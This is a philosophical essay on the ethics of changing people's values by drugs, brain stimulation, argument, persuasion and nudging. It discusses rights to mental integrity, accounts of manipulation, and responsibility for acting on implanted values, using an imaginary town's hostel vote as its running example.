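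Control explains some cases better than effort does. A patient who adjusts her own brain stimulator makes no effort to produce its effects, yet she decides what happens to her. The device may increase her control by letting her adjust functions that she could not change through effort. A problem arises when someone else operates it without her consent. Focquaert and Schermer welcome the suggestion about control and say they will consider treating active participation as one aspect of it.

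But if control is what matters, whether an influence works through the senses is only a rough guide to whether people can control it. The prisoners in Douglas's example see the green walls but have little control over their calming effect. A resident who knows that the water from one of two taps is drugged can avoid the drug by using the other tap. The evolutionary argument seems the weakest part of the proposal, since people evolved to respond to faces, voices and the approval of their group, and propagandists exploit those responses.

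### Suddenness, refusal and endorsement

Elizabeth Shaw, a legal scholar at the University of Aberdeen, distinguishes three easily confused features of a change in values: how suddenly it comes, whether the person can refuse it along the way, and whether they rationally endorse it. Her comment accompanies a reply by Schermer and Focquaert (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*.

Drugs can change values gradually and arguments can change them suddenly, so speed does not distinguish the two. Shaw imagines a weekly injection that makes someone slightly more empathetic over several months, with plenty of opportunities to stop. She also imagines a reckless driver who hears a crash victim speak and immediately resolves never to drive that way again. Nobody would worry that the talk undermined his autonomy just because it worked so quickly.

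Whether a person can refuse the change is no better as a test. A person may find a moral argument impossible to resist and wish she had never heard it, because its conclusion goes against her interests. Giving up the power to refuse can also serve a person's own aims. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens and live, and an instant cure might do more for an addict's autonomy than a long treatment that he could abandon.

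Shaw does find a difference on the remaining point, endorsement. A moral argument changes someone's mind only through her own moral reasoning, whereas a drug gives her no reason to change. Anyone who wants to use the drug must therefore obtain her consent beforehand and her endorsement afterwards. Shaw does not claim that the drug necessarily leaves her less autonomous. A natural fall in certain hormones could make risks less attractive to her without reducing her autonomy. If another person secretly lowered her hormones to manipulate her behaviour, she might end up in the same condition, but that person would have wronged her by failing to respect her as an autonomous agent, even if her powers of reasoning suffered no lasting damage.

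Shaw's test also catches some influences that work through the senses. Subliminal messages and hypnosis work only if the recipient grasps certain concepts, even if unconsciously, but they give no good reason to change. Deception can also change people without giving them a good reason. Someone might tell a weak-willed man that a dummy pill strengthens self-control, and believing this might lead him to exert more.

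In reply, Schermer and Focquaert place hypnosis towards the passive end of their scale and subliminal messages at the very end, and stress that they never equated "direct" with "passive". On refusal, they follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in distinguishing autonomy as the right to make one's own choices for any reason from autonomy as the ability to govern oneself by one's own convictions. A forced cure might improve an addict's ability to govern himself and still infringe his right to choose. The objection does not apply to Ulysses, because he agreed in advance.

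They add that argument has limits even when everyone behaves well. People can decide for good reasons to become more empathetic or less aggressive, but reasoning may not be enough to change them, and they may need practice or perhaps a drug. The same is partly true of values. An opponent of the organiser might convince a resident that strangers deserve help, but the resident might still have to spend some evenings at the hostel before she cared about them. If we accepted only changes produced by argument alone, we would have to reject much ordinary moral education. Shaw and the two authors avoid this result because they allow other methods when the person chooses them.

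### From control to a right over one's mind

Bublitz and his fellow legal scholar Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). Its main premise, according to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025), is that everyone has a right to control their own state of mind. The negative side of the right protects people from severe interference by the state and others. The positive side, according to *The various faces of vulnerability* (2023), protects people who want to alter their own minds, including with drugs or brain stimulation. The chemist therefore violates this right, which would also protect a resident who chose to take the drug.

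Bublitz and Merkel point out that cutting a stranger's hair can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) reports their examples of interference, which include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite enhancer, an online shop that uses subliminal images, and an implanted electrode that covertly modulates brain activity. Bublitz and Merkel think it is obvious that governments must not use such tools to change people's desires and beliefs, and they infer that people must have a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg think this inference is too quick, because perhaps governments should keep out of people's minds simply because their meddling usually does more harm than good.

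Douglas and Forsberg offer a comparison that better supports the right. A well-meaning barista secretly puts a mild, short-acting antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks unhappy. Another barista gives a wheezy customer a mild asthma drug in the same way. Both drugs help and affect the body to a similar degree, but giving the antidepressant seems to them more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain why.

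The law already offers some protection. For example, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for "physical and mental integrity". But *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) notes that such provisions do not explain what mental integrity is.

### Douglas's argument from cases

In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, Douglas (2024) has since defended a moral right against such interference, in addition to any legal one. The right places a duty on others, which weightier considerations can override. He argues for it by elimination, describing a wrong and then changing the story so that one explanation after another no longer applies.

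Lucien has been feeling gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate attaches electrodes to his head and runs a small current through the mood centres of his brain. Lucien's mood improves for a week. As the housemate knew beforehand, the current has no other effects except those that follow from feeling better. Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien.

| Case | What is different | Explanation that no longer applies |
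|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A brain tumour already fixes Lucien's gloom at a level he cannot alter | The housemate reduces his control |
| Spiked Coffee | A barista's drug already causes all his gloom | The housemate makes his mood less independent of other people |
| Dream Modulation | The drug causes gloom only in wordless dreams that he never remembers | The housemate interferes with his rational or autonomous thought |
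| Mentally Inert Neuromodulation | The current alters his brain as much but has no effect on his mind | (Tests whether interference with the body explains everything) |

Lucien's lack of a chance to refuse cannot fully explain why the intervention is wrong. We may compliment a stranger on his clothes or tell him off for dropping litter without asking first, although both change his state of mind. The right to refuse an action depends on some deeper right against it. Most candidates for that deeper right do not apply in Dream Modulation, yet Douglas still finds the intervention at least mildly wrong. The electrodes infringe Lucien's right over his body, but the same bodily change without any mental effect would seem less serious, or at least wrong in a different way. Douglas concludes that Lucien also has a right over his mind.

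The Tumour case is a problem for Bublitz's view, which rests on control. Lucien has no control over his gloom, so his housemate cannot take that control away, yet the housemate still seems to wrong him. Bublitz could answer that people should have the final say over attempts to change their minds even when they cannot make the changes themselves. Douglas would then ask why people are entitled to a say over electrodes but not over compliments.

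Douglas also considers whether some rival right might explain the Lucien cases. A right not to have others control one's mind seems too narrow, because the act would be just as wrong with an unreliable device whose effects the housemate could not control. A right against influences that are hard to avoid also seems too narrow, because the act would still be wrong if Lucien had known of the plan and never got round to locking his bedroom door.

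The argument depends heavily on people's reactions to strange cases, and those reactions weaken as the cases become more trivial. Many people will feel strongly about someone running a current through a sleeping man's head, but may feel little about a slightly brighter dream he will never recall. Even if Douglas is right about the dream, the case shows only a mild wrong.

*Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (Douglas 2026), a short article about one page of Douglas's book, also suggests that how grave an interference is may depend on the importance of the mental states involved. A state can be important because much else in the mind depends on it, as with some people's trust in the scientific method, or because the person identifies with it, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. Values are often important in both ways. If Douglas is right, secretly changing someone's concern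 for strangers is far more serious than lifting their mood for a week.

He is unsure whether side effects on the mind count as well. Suppose a mood-boosting drug in someone's coffee leads, over the following days, to a passion for model trains. Perhaps only the change in mood matters, or the new passion may make the interference greater. The answer would affect how we judge the chemist whose sedative dulled people's concern for strangers. If side effects count, the chemist interfered with the residents' values as well as their tempers, and so wronged them more gravely, even though nobody could have predicted the effect.

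### Self-ownership and insensitivity to reasons

Douglas also argues in *Protecting Minds* that we own ourselves, and therefore our minds, which gives us a right against interference with them. This second argument relies less on unusual cases, and it gives the right a foundation that the argument from cases lacks, but only for people who accept self-ownership. Many reject it, partly because the philosopher Robert Nozick used it to argue against redistributive taxation. The argument also needs an account of which actions count as interference, since owning a field gives someone grounds to object when others plough it but not when they describe it unkindly to a buyer.

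In the 2024 article, Douglas counted a change of mind as interference if someone produced it by purely physical means. He presented this as a safe starting point and suspected that the category was wider. In another version of the dream case, the housemate plays a noise like the buzz of a lamp that was in the room when Lucien once received good news. The noise brightens the dream by stirring a faint memory of his happiness. The housemate again seems to interfere with Lucien's mind, but the physical definition does not cover this case because the association is a mental process.

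In the book, Douglas replaces the physical definition with a test of whether the process is insensitive to reasons. Roughly, a process is insensitive if it would have produced the same change whatever the reasons were. Suppose someone comes to believe that it will rain because an honest friend reports the forecast. If the forecast had been for sunshine, the friend would have said so and the person's belief would have been different. An electrode that stimulated the right circuits would make the person believe it will rain even if the sky were clear.

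This explains why some psychological influence belongs in the same category as drugs. A video platform might use subliminal images to create pleasant associations with a product, and viewers would form them whether the product was excellent or useless. A games company might use loot boxes to strengthen players' desire to continue, whether or not playing more would benefit them. Douglas says in *New Book*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post, that both practices "likely fall within this scope".

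His caution seems justified in the case of loot boxes. A games company could argue that players enjoy the prizes, that enjoyment is a reason to play, and that the desire to play therefore responds to a reason. The best reply is probably that random rewards make the desire far stronger than the prizes justify. But this makes sensitivity to reasons a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much insensitivity is too much.

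The test identifies a difference in how values are changed that is separate from the effects, so supporters of parity are wrong if they think that only effects matter. But they are right that a change is not worse just because it is made directly through the brain. Suppose that subliminal images in the local news had altered the residents' values exactly as much as the drug did. The broadcaster and the chemist would have interfered equally with the residents' minds. The chemist would also have wronged the residents by putting a substance into their bodies without consent, but giving them an asthma drug without consent would be wrong for the same reason, even if it left their values unchanged.

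### Objections to the right

Douglas's research team took most seriously the objection that the right would prohibit too much. According to their project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, the right might rule out everyday and widely accepted influences, including standard marketing techniques. Few shoppers think a supermarket wrongs them by filling its entrance with the smell of bread.

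Douglas can limit the right to significant changes, just as switching on a light sends light into people's eyes without infringing their rights over their bodies. People can also waive the right by consenting, or forfeit it. He can accept some of the implications too, since he believes that people wrong us through some online influence. But these replies do not cover wearing perfume on a date to make oneself more attractive, an example he mentions himself. Attraction can be a significant change, the perfume works without giving reasons, and the other person has not obviously waived the right. Insensitivity to reasons therefore cannot be enough to make an influence a wrong, and in the book Douglas claims only that the right covers *some* influences of this kind.

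Another difficulty is that, under the extended mind thesis, a diary can be part of someone's mind, so tearing out a page would seem to infringe the right just as a drug does. Douglas is willing to accept this, but he says that anyone who finds it absurd can limit the right to the parts of the mind inside the body. His reason is that where the mind ends is a separate question from how much of it deserves protection.

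*The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) instead proposes a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. This right doesn't easily explain what is wrong with Dream Modulation, since Lucien's dreams were never a response to reasons. Someone who doesn't find it intuitive that Lucien is wronged might prefer this simpler right. The choice between the two accounts makes little difference for values, because people do hold values for reasons. On either account, the chemist wrongs the residents.

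### Are people responsible for acting on implanted values?

None of this settles whether the drugged residents are to blame for closing the hostel. Philosophers already disagreed about Mele's Beth, who endorses the values that neuroscientists gave her. Derk Pereboom has developed such cases into an argument about free will, and *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) sets out its four stages. In each stage, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons, after deliberating in a way that meets several well-known conditions for responsibility. For example, his desires fit his character, and he can understand and apply moral reasons.

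1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates. This makes his reasoning more selfish and guarantees that he will decide to kill, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to reason in a way that is often selfish.
3. Plum's home and community trained him rigorously to reason in that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where determinism is true, so earlier causes guarantee everything he does.

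Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible later in the series. He concludes that an ordinary person in a deterministic world would not be responsible either. Even if a machine that formed by chance had done the same to Plum, with no manipulators involved, Pereboom thinks Plum would not be responsible, because factors beyond his control would still have determined his decision.

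Philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism reply in two ways. Some take a hard line and say that even the manipulated Plum is responsible if he meets the right conditions, and McKenna takes a similar view of Beth. Others take a soft line, excusing the manipulated Plum and looking for a difference between him and an ordinary person.

Buckareff takes the soft line and argues that Plum does not even act intentionally in the first case. He starts from Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. The climber's desire caused his grip to loosen, but he did not drop the man intentionally, because the desire caused the movement in the wrong way. Christopher Peacocke imagines a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and produces exactly the nerve impulses needed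 to carry them out. The person's body does what he intended, but the neurophysiologist controls whether it moves. Buckareff argues that Plum's decision is likewise not an exercise of his own agency, because a second agent intervenes in the neural process and guarantees its outcome.

The comparison is questionable. Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes after the person has formed an intention, whereas Plum still has to deliberate after the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom designed the case so that Plum would seem to act intentionally. Someone who shares that impression could say that the neuroscientists changed what Plum cared about but left the decision to him.

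Even if Buckareff is right about Plum, his argument does not obviously extend to the town. The chemist's drug changed the residents' lasting values, and nobody interfered with their brains as they weighed up the vote. They are more like Plum in the second case, and Buckareff limits his argument to the first. He does mention other philosophers who treat remote manipulation in a similar way because the manipulated person carries out the manipulator's plan. But the organiser had a plan too, so the fact that somebody intended the outcome cannot justify excusing the drugged residents and not her audience. Anyone who wants to excuse only the residents has to appeal to how they acquired their values, as Mele does.

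### More responsible, or the only one responsible?

Suppose that the drugged residents are not to blame for the closure. The chemist may then be the only person to blame for it, whereas the organiser shares responsibility with willing voters. It does not follow that the chemist is more to blame than the organiser. That inference again treats blame as a fixed amount to be divided among those responsible, but excusing the residents does not change what the chemist intended, knew or did.

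The choice between hard and soft lines therefore matters less for the intervener's blame than for that of the person changed. The residents may share the blame with the chemist if McKenna is right, but not if Buckareff's approach can be extended to them. The chemist is equally to blame for the closure either way. Pereboom's argument, by contrast, applies to everybody. If determinism is true and he is right, causes beyond the chemist's control also determined the decision to use the drug, and nobody deserves blame for it. People who want to excuse the residents but blame the chemist therefore cannot rely on his argument alone.

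The chemist can still be more blameworthy overall, because drugging the residents was a separate wrong. If the drug is reliable, whoever administers it may also be able to predict the results better than any campaigner could, as Pereboom's neuroscientists can when they press the button. A good opinion poll would narrow that gap by improving the campaigner's predictions.

Buckareff's view has a more radical implication for cases of moment-by-moment control. If Plum performs no intentional action when the neuroscientists press their button, they kill White themselves, using Plum's body, rather than getting Plum to commit murder. The most extreme form of direct intervention would then also be direct action, and the neuroscientists could not point to Plum's choice, because he would not have made one.

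Costs, unlike blame, have to be divided. If the organiser and the voters split the £200,000 bill for reopening the hostel equally, the organiser pays £100,000. If the drugged residents owe nothing, the chemist pays the full £200,000. Being the only one responsible therefore increases the chemist's liability but not the chemist's blame.

The residents' responsibility may also change once they learn about the drug. They can then reconsider the vote, ask for an antidote or reopen the hostel, and a resident who does none of these has made a new choice. It is hard to say how much to blame her for that choice, because she judges the drug's effects by the values it gave her, and by those values the town may seem better off.

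## Can persuasion wrong the person persuaded?

The chemist wrongs the residents by drugging them, even if no refugee ever loses a bed. The organiser seems to wrong none of them, because her leaflet gives them reasons, which they can reject if they find them weak.

### Why giving reasons seems innocent

Philosophers often use rational persuasion as their standard example of permissible influence. John Stuart Mill, as Cholbi (2016) reads him, ruled out compulsion and control as ways of moving people to act, but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, describe the usual thought behind this: listeners can still make up their own minds, so the speaker respects their autonomy. They think this is too simple, and begin with a definition meant to cover the uncontroversial cases. A speaker rationally persuades a listener to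 adopt an attitude if:

1. the speaker brings it about that the listener adopts it;
2. the speaker does so only by giving the listener reasons for it;
3. the listener adopts it because she recognises some of those reasons;
4. the speaker intends all of this.

Threats and bribes don't count as persuasion, because they work by creating a new reason. Changing someone's mind by accident isn't persuasion either. Suppose a man phones a friend to warn her that her old handset is insecure. She doesn't care about privacy, but she notices during the call how bad the sound is and decides to buy a new one.

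### Three accounts of manipulation

Most people distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, but the line between them is hard to draw. Suppose a speaker at a residents' meeting wants a listener to stop seeing refugees as welcome neighbours. The local refugee hostel has housed 200 people, four of whom were later convicted of theft or assault. He tells her those four true stories, and she goes home believing that refugees are unusually dangerous. He knows, but doesn't mention, that the refugees' conviction rate of 2% is lower than the 3% rate among the town's adults.

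Leaving things out can't be enough to make a speaker a manipulator, since every speaker has to do it. But that doesn't excuse every omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes a similar point with the example of a man on a train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. It would still be wrong for him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for an interview.

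On one account, manipulators deceive, and the speaker manipulates his listener because he uses true statements to give her a false belief. Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* has a comparable case. David and Jack both like Susan, and Jack prefers to date fellow Catholics. David tells Jack that he saw Susan at a synagogue, knowing that she is Catholic and was there only to discuss a charity event.

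Gorin rejects the deception account because some people manipulate others without deceiving them about anything. In one example, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses, and he is open about why he is doing it.

Perhaps, then, manipulators exploit a weakness. On this account, the speaker might manipulate his listener even if he told her both conviction rates, if he counted on four vivid stories to outweigh the figures in her mind. Gorin describes a similar case. Patients are more likely to accept an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A doctor who chooses the wording to get the answer she wants manipulates her patient, even though she withholds nothing.

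But a manipulator can also rely on a listener's good judgement. Gorin imagines someone who spends two months earning a friend's trust with sound arguments and sensible advice so that she will believe an outrageous lie he plans to tell her. If she later learned of his plan, she could fairly say that he had been manipulating her all along, even though trusting someone who keeps being right is not a weakness.

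Gorin himself proposes that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. Douglas's reasons-sensitivity test applies to the process that changes the listener's mind, whereas Gorin also considers how the speaker chose what to say. He builds on the philosopher Claudia Mills's observation that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is a good one. On this account, the speaker manipulates his listener if he chose the stories because they frighten people. That would be true even if refugees really were dangerous, because he would have led her to the truth only by luck.

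Barristers pose a problem for this proposal. A barrister would argue for the other side if it had hired her, and she chooses her points for their effect on the jury. Yet few people would say that she manipulates jurors who know what her job is. Gorin could reply that the trial as a whole tracks reasons, because the other side has a barrister too. But then the speaker could defend himself by saying that a supporter of the hostel also spoke at the meeting, and accepting that defence seems too generous to somebody who hid the conviction rate.

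All three accounts condemn the original speaker, but they disagree about one of the variations on him.

| What the speaker does | Deception | Exploiting a weakness | Failing to track reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the conviction rates and relies on fear | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| States the rates and relies on the stories to outweigh them | Not manipulation, if he is open about his aim | Manipulation | Manipulation |
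| Wrongly but sincerely believes that the stories are typical | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate the norms of belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator himself accepts. Werner (2024) discusses Robert Noggle's version in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Since the influencer's own standards determine whether the influence is manipulative, the sincere speaker isn't a manipulator on this account either.

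He may still have wronged his listener by not checking the figures. She will be just as afraid as if he had tricked her, and the refugees will be no better off. Whether he manipulated her is therefore a different question from whether he is responsible for how she now sees the refugees.

### When true reasons wrong the listener

Mitchell and Douglas avoid the dispute about definitions. They list five features that plausibly make an influence wrong unless something outweighs them: it interferes with the listener's autonomy, leads her into a mistake, treats her as less than an equal, harms her, or comes from somebody who lacks the standing to exert it. They argue that rational persuasion can have all of them.

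In their simplest case, Charles wants to know whether a shop is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed but wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that none of the customers he has spoken to today mentioned that it was closed. All of this is true, and Charles sensibly concludes that the shop is open. Daphne has given him only reasons, yet she has misled him and wasted his time.

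One could reply that Daphne deceives Charles and therefore doesn't rationally persuade him. Rational persuasion would then wrong no one, but only by definition. To know whether a speaker had rationally persuaded someone, we would have to know what she left out and why, as well as whether she gave reasons. The organiser could no longer clear herself by showing that every sentence in her leaflets was true.

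Mitchell and Douglas also disagree with Mills about politicians who tailor their message. Mills describes a politician who talks about jobs in a struggling neighbourhood and doesn't bring up his support for gay rights there. He talks about that support to a gay and lesbian lobbying group, but doesn't mention that he plans to cut AIDS research. She finds this acceptable, because nobody can cover everything at every event. Mitchell and Douglas object that he chooses his topics to win votes. Both audiences may care about what he omits, and may assume that he would have mentioned anything important to them.

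They think online platforms make these wrongs more common, because a speaker can reach vast numbers of people and choose who hears which reasons. They leave open whether software can itself wrong people by persuading them. Even weak evidence can be effective online. In an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, people who saw a petition from 31,000 supposed scientists lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus on climate change. When they also learned that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, the two messages cancelled each other out. But the petition was itself misleading, so the experiment doesn't show that selectively presented truths would work as well.

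### Persuasion as paternalism

A listener can sometimes have a legitimate complaint against a persuader who tells her the whole truth. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if it stems from distrust of her ability to run her own life, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is hers to decide. Mitchell and Douglas apply this to the case of Bertha, who has just found out that she is pregnant and has plenty of time to decide what to do. Alice, an acquaintance, immediately presents her with excellent arguments for one option. Bertha can ignore them, but Alice has made it harder for her to think the question through by herself and has implied that Bertha couldn't.

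If Bertha has already decided when Alice advises her, Alice implies that Bertha chose wrongly, which Mitchell and Douglas consider even more disrespectful. A close friend might say the same things without giving offence.

Tsai's critics mostly dispute his explanation of what makes persuasion wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that persuasion can be objectionable, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. That would explain why Alice's arguments become acceptable as soon as Bertha asks for them. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry in order to improve her beliefs.

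Neither version of the complaint fits political campaigns well. The organiser wants to get the hostel closed, not to improve her neighbours' lives or understanding. The vote also decides where other people will sleep, so it isn't a private matter like Bertha's pregnancy. A resident can ask the organiser to stop knocking on his door, but he can hardly claim that nobody should argue with him about a decision that might leave others homeless.

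### Does political persuasion leave a debt?

Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that trying to change a person's political beliefs is generally disrespectful unless something about the situation removes or outweighs the disrespect. He still thinks persuasion is sometimes a duty.

His argument relies on two assumptions about psychology. People maintain their political beliefs largely for personal reasons that have nothing to do with truth, such as keeping their place in a community. They, or the people around them, also treat those beliefs as proof of good judgement. Imagine a resident whose friends all oppose the hostel. She could lose them by changing her mind, and she would be insulted to hear that they are the reason she opposes it. Anyone who tries to persuade her faces a choice:

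- Ignoring what the belief does for her is insensitive.
- Telling her that she holds it to keep her friends is uncivil, because it attacks her pride in her own judgement.
- Quietly working around her attachment to her friends is manipulative.

Marshall illustrates the last option with a technique that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested on voters' doorsteps. A canvasser listens without judging, tells a story about someone such as an undocumented immigrant, and encourages the voter to say aloud what follows from it. The conversations take about ten minutes and shift opinions by several percentage points for several months. Marshall objects that the canvassers appear open-minded when they are not, and that they use the voter's psychology without telling her about their training. He adds that the technique could probably serve the opposite cause equally well.

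He holds that fully informed consent can remove the disrespect, while protecting immigrants from violence may outweigh it without removing it. In that case, the voter can still reasonably resent the technique, and the canvasser may owe her an apology or some other repair. If the resident does lose her friends after changing her mind, repair might mean helping her find new ones. The persuader can have this forward-looking responsibility even if she was right to persuade.

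Marshall argues that good motives don't cancel such debts. If you hide the car keys of a cousin who plans to drive to a white supremacist convention, you might be justified and still owe him an apology. The comparison seems unfair to persuaders, because the cousin can't drive without his keys, whereas the resident can listen to an argument and keep her opinion. Marshall could answer that people can't always keep a belief after hearing a strong objection to it. But in that case the resident's own assessment of the objection stops her from keeping the belief, and it is odd to call that an interference with her agency.

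The psychology is also open to doubt. Marshall himself mentions the many failed replications in social science, and Alexander Coppock's research, which suggests that information moves people's political views slightly whichever side they are on. A persuader doesn't face Marshall's choice with a resident who opposes the hostel mainly because of what she has read about it.

Silence isn't obviously more respectful than persuasion. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats persuasion as an essential way of recognising other people's rational agency, and Marshall agrees that refusing to argue with someone can be condescending. Marshall's argument is most convincing as a claim about particular methods. It supports some criticism of the canvassers, but much less of an organiser who openly tells the people she convinces what she wants and why.

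### Credit for moral reform

Suppose a hostel volunteer avoids all of these wrongs. She picks a suitable moment, hides nothing, and convinces a resident with good arguments that he should care more about strangers. He has no complaint, and the arguments may fully justify the change, but the volunteer still brought it about. Under Mitchell and Douglas's definition, a speaker who meets their conditions has *brought it about* that the listener adopts the attitude.

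The volunteer changed the resident's mind, even if only by pointing out reasons. Similarly, a passer-by who tells a family that their roof is on fire gets them out of the house, although she only points out a reason to leave.

We readily hold speakers responsible for changing people's minds when the result is good. People credit Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and campaigned for its abolition, with turning many Americans against it. His audiences were free to reject his arguments, and many did. If a listener's free and reasoned agreement relieved the speaker of responsibility, Douglass would deserve no credit for the minds he changed, and reformers in general would deserve less credit the better they argued.

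We credit reformers with the changes they cause, as well as admiring their courage and effort. If two equally brave campaigners make equally good speeches, one to a full hall and the other to a hall emptied by a snowstorm, we admire them equally but credit only the first with changing the town. Khoury, who denies that people are blameworthy for consequences, could say that this extra credit only records what she caused. He would have to say the same about the organiser, so his view doesn't favour influencers who do harm.

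A defender of the organiser could instead claim that a listener's free choice cancels a persuader's blame but not his credit. This is hard to justify. Someone who adopts a better value for good reasons has judged well, and the change seems very much his own. If his judgement doesn't cancel the reformer's credit, it is unclear why the poorer judgement of someone who adopts a worse value should cancel the organiser's blame.

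Marshall's example of respectful engagement is a less clear test. The blues musician Daryl Davis approached the Ku Klux Klan leader Roger Kelly because he wanted to understand his views. They talked for years, and Kelly left the Klan. Many people would credit Davis with that, although by his own account he did not set out to change Kelly's mind. They may be praising his patience, or he may have come to foresee the effect the conversations might have on Kelly. A reformer who plans to change people's values is a closer counterpart to the organiser. Crediting the speaker takes nothing away from the listener in either case, and Kelly deserves credit for leaving.

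A persuader can also deserve credit for a change even if her method was at fault. One of Broockman and Kalla's canvassers who makes a voter less hostile to immigrants can take some credit for the change and still owe the voter an apology for how she achieved it.

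## Is shaping people's surroundings less serious than acting on their minds?

The planner in the imaginary town changed the places residents passed through and the news they heard, rather than arguing with them or drugging them. He has a defence that the organiser and the chemist seem to lack, which is that every town has bus routes and news bulletins, and these would have shaped the residents' outlook to some extent whoever designed them.

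### From one choice to a value

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar defence famous in *Nudge* (2008). They call the setting in which people make decisions "choice architecture". The Cato Institute's *Some Noodging About Nudging* quotes a definition of a nudge as any feature of that setting that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding an option or changing the incentives much. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas give the examples of an employer who enrols new staff in a pension scheme by default and a charity that uses heart-warming pictures to attract donations.

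A nudge can steer a choice without changing anyone's values. A customer who takes a salad because it is the first thing she sees may care no more about her health than before. But she may eat in the same place 200 times a year. Salad can become a habit and then a taste, her lunch companions may pick up the habit, and eventually she may think less of people who eat badly, herself included, which is a change in her values.

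The planner could change values in the same way. Suppose he reroutes a bus that used to stop outside the hostel. On any one morning, this only changes where people wait. But after several years, few residents may know a refugee by name, and an appeal for help from the hostel may seem like other people's concern. Still, many nudges probably have no lasting effect.

A single large choice can also change someone's values. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for Changing Selves* challenges this test with a case in which a government nudges someone into becoming a parent. Afterwards the parent greatly values bringing up the child, so the nudge passes, even though it changed the person's ends instead of helping with the ends they already had. Subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might pass too. Fabian and Dold (2022) report in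 *Agentic preferences* that several critics see preferences that depend on the nudge itself as a serious obstacle to nudging.

Judging the nudge by people's earlier values doesn't always work either, because they may not have settled what they value. Raskoff considers someone torn between law and another career, who would still be torn if one of the jobs paid slightly better. People like this decide how to weigh their values, or what kind of person to be, when they choose. Raskoff calls this "formative autonomy", and a nudge towards law may pre-empt it.

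Thaler and Sunstein also require a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid. That condition suits single choices better than values, as one of Kiener and Douglas's cases shows, although it involves a brain implant. Daniel controls the implant, which prevents his epileptic seizures, and finds a setting that makes him feel profoundly calm. He chooses it more and more often until the pursuit of calm begins to dominate his life. He could have declined each increase, but the overall change was still not easy to avoid. Similarly, a customer who can reach past the salad on any given day can't so easily set aside a taste for it that she has acquired over 200 lunches.

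### The Mere Substitution Defence

In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022), Douglas compares two ways for a university cafeteria to get people to eat more healthily. In Cafeteria Nudge, the staff keep the healthiest food at eye level, because customers tend to choose what they notice. In Cafeteria Spray, the staff use a sprinkler system to release a safe drug that gives anyone who inhales it a mild desire for flavours typical of vegetables. It is widely known that some cafeterias do such things, but most customers don't suspect this one and the staff don't tell them. Many people find Cafeteria Spray more troubling than Cafeteria Nudge.

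Defenders of nudging often argue that a nudge only replaces one influence with another. Douglas calls this the Mere Substitution Defence and numbers its steps:

1. Every influence that the intervention has on people's choices is of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. If that is true of an intervention, it does not wrong the people it influences.
3. The intervention therefore does not wrong them.

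Any two influences differ in some way, even if only because Jack stocked the shelves on a day when Jill would otherwise have done it. Douglas therefore counts a new influence as different in kind only if it is more morally problematic than the one it replaces.

The defence seems to fit Cafeteria Nudge, because something has to be at eye level. But the nudge differs from a random arrangement in two ways that might matter morally. The staff intend it to influence customers, and it probably steers them towards different food. The second difference could matter to a customer who has freely decided that he prefers unhealthy food, if the old arrangement happened to favour it. Most nudges differ from what they replace in both ways, so defenders have to say that neither difference always matters.

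If this defence excuses the nudge, it seems to excuse spraying the drug as well. Chemistry always influences what people want. For example, a hormone called angiotensin II affects how thirsty they are, and its level depends indirectly on how salty their food is. Pregnancy hormones can cause cravings. Chemical influences like these would have affected the customers' choice of lunch anyway, and the spray replaces some of these influences with others. The new influences are intentional and favour different food, but the same is true of the nudge.

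The objection that the spray feels different or has a stronger effect doesn't apply if the staff use a drug whose effects are barely distinguishable from those of ordinary body chemistry. The small differences that remain can't matter, because nudges involve them too. If the staff would otherwise have put bottled water at eye level to save time restocking, the salads they put there instead would probably attract customers slightly more or less strongly than the water would have.

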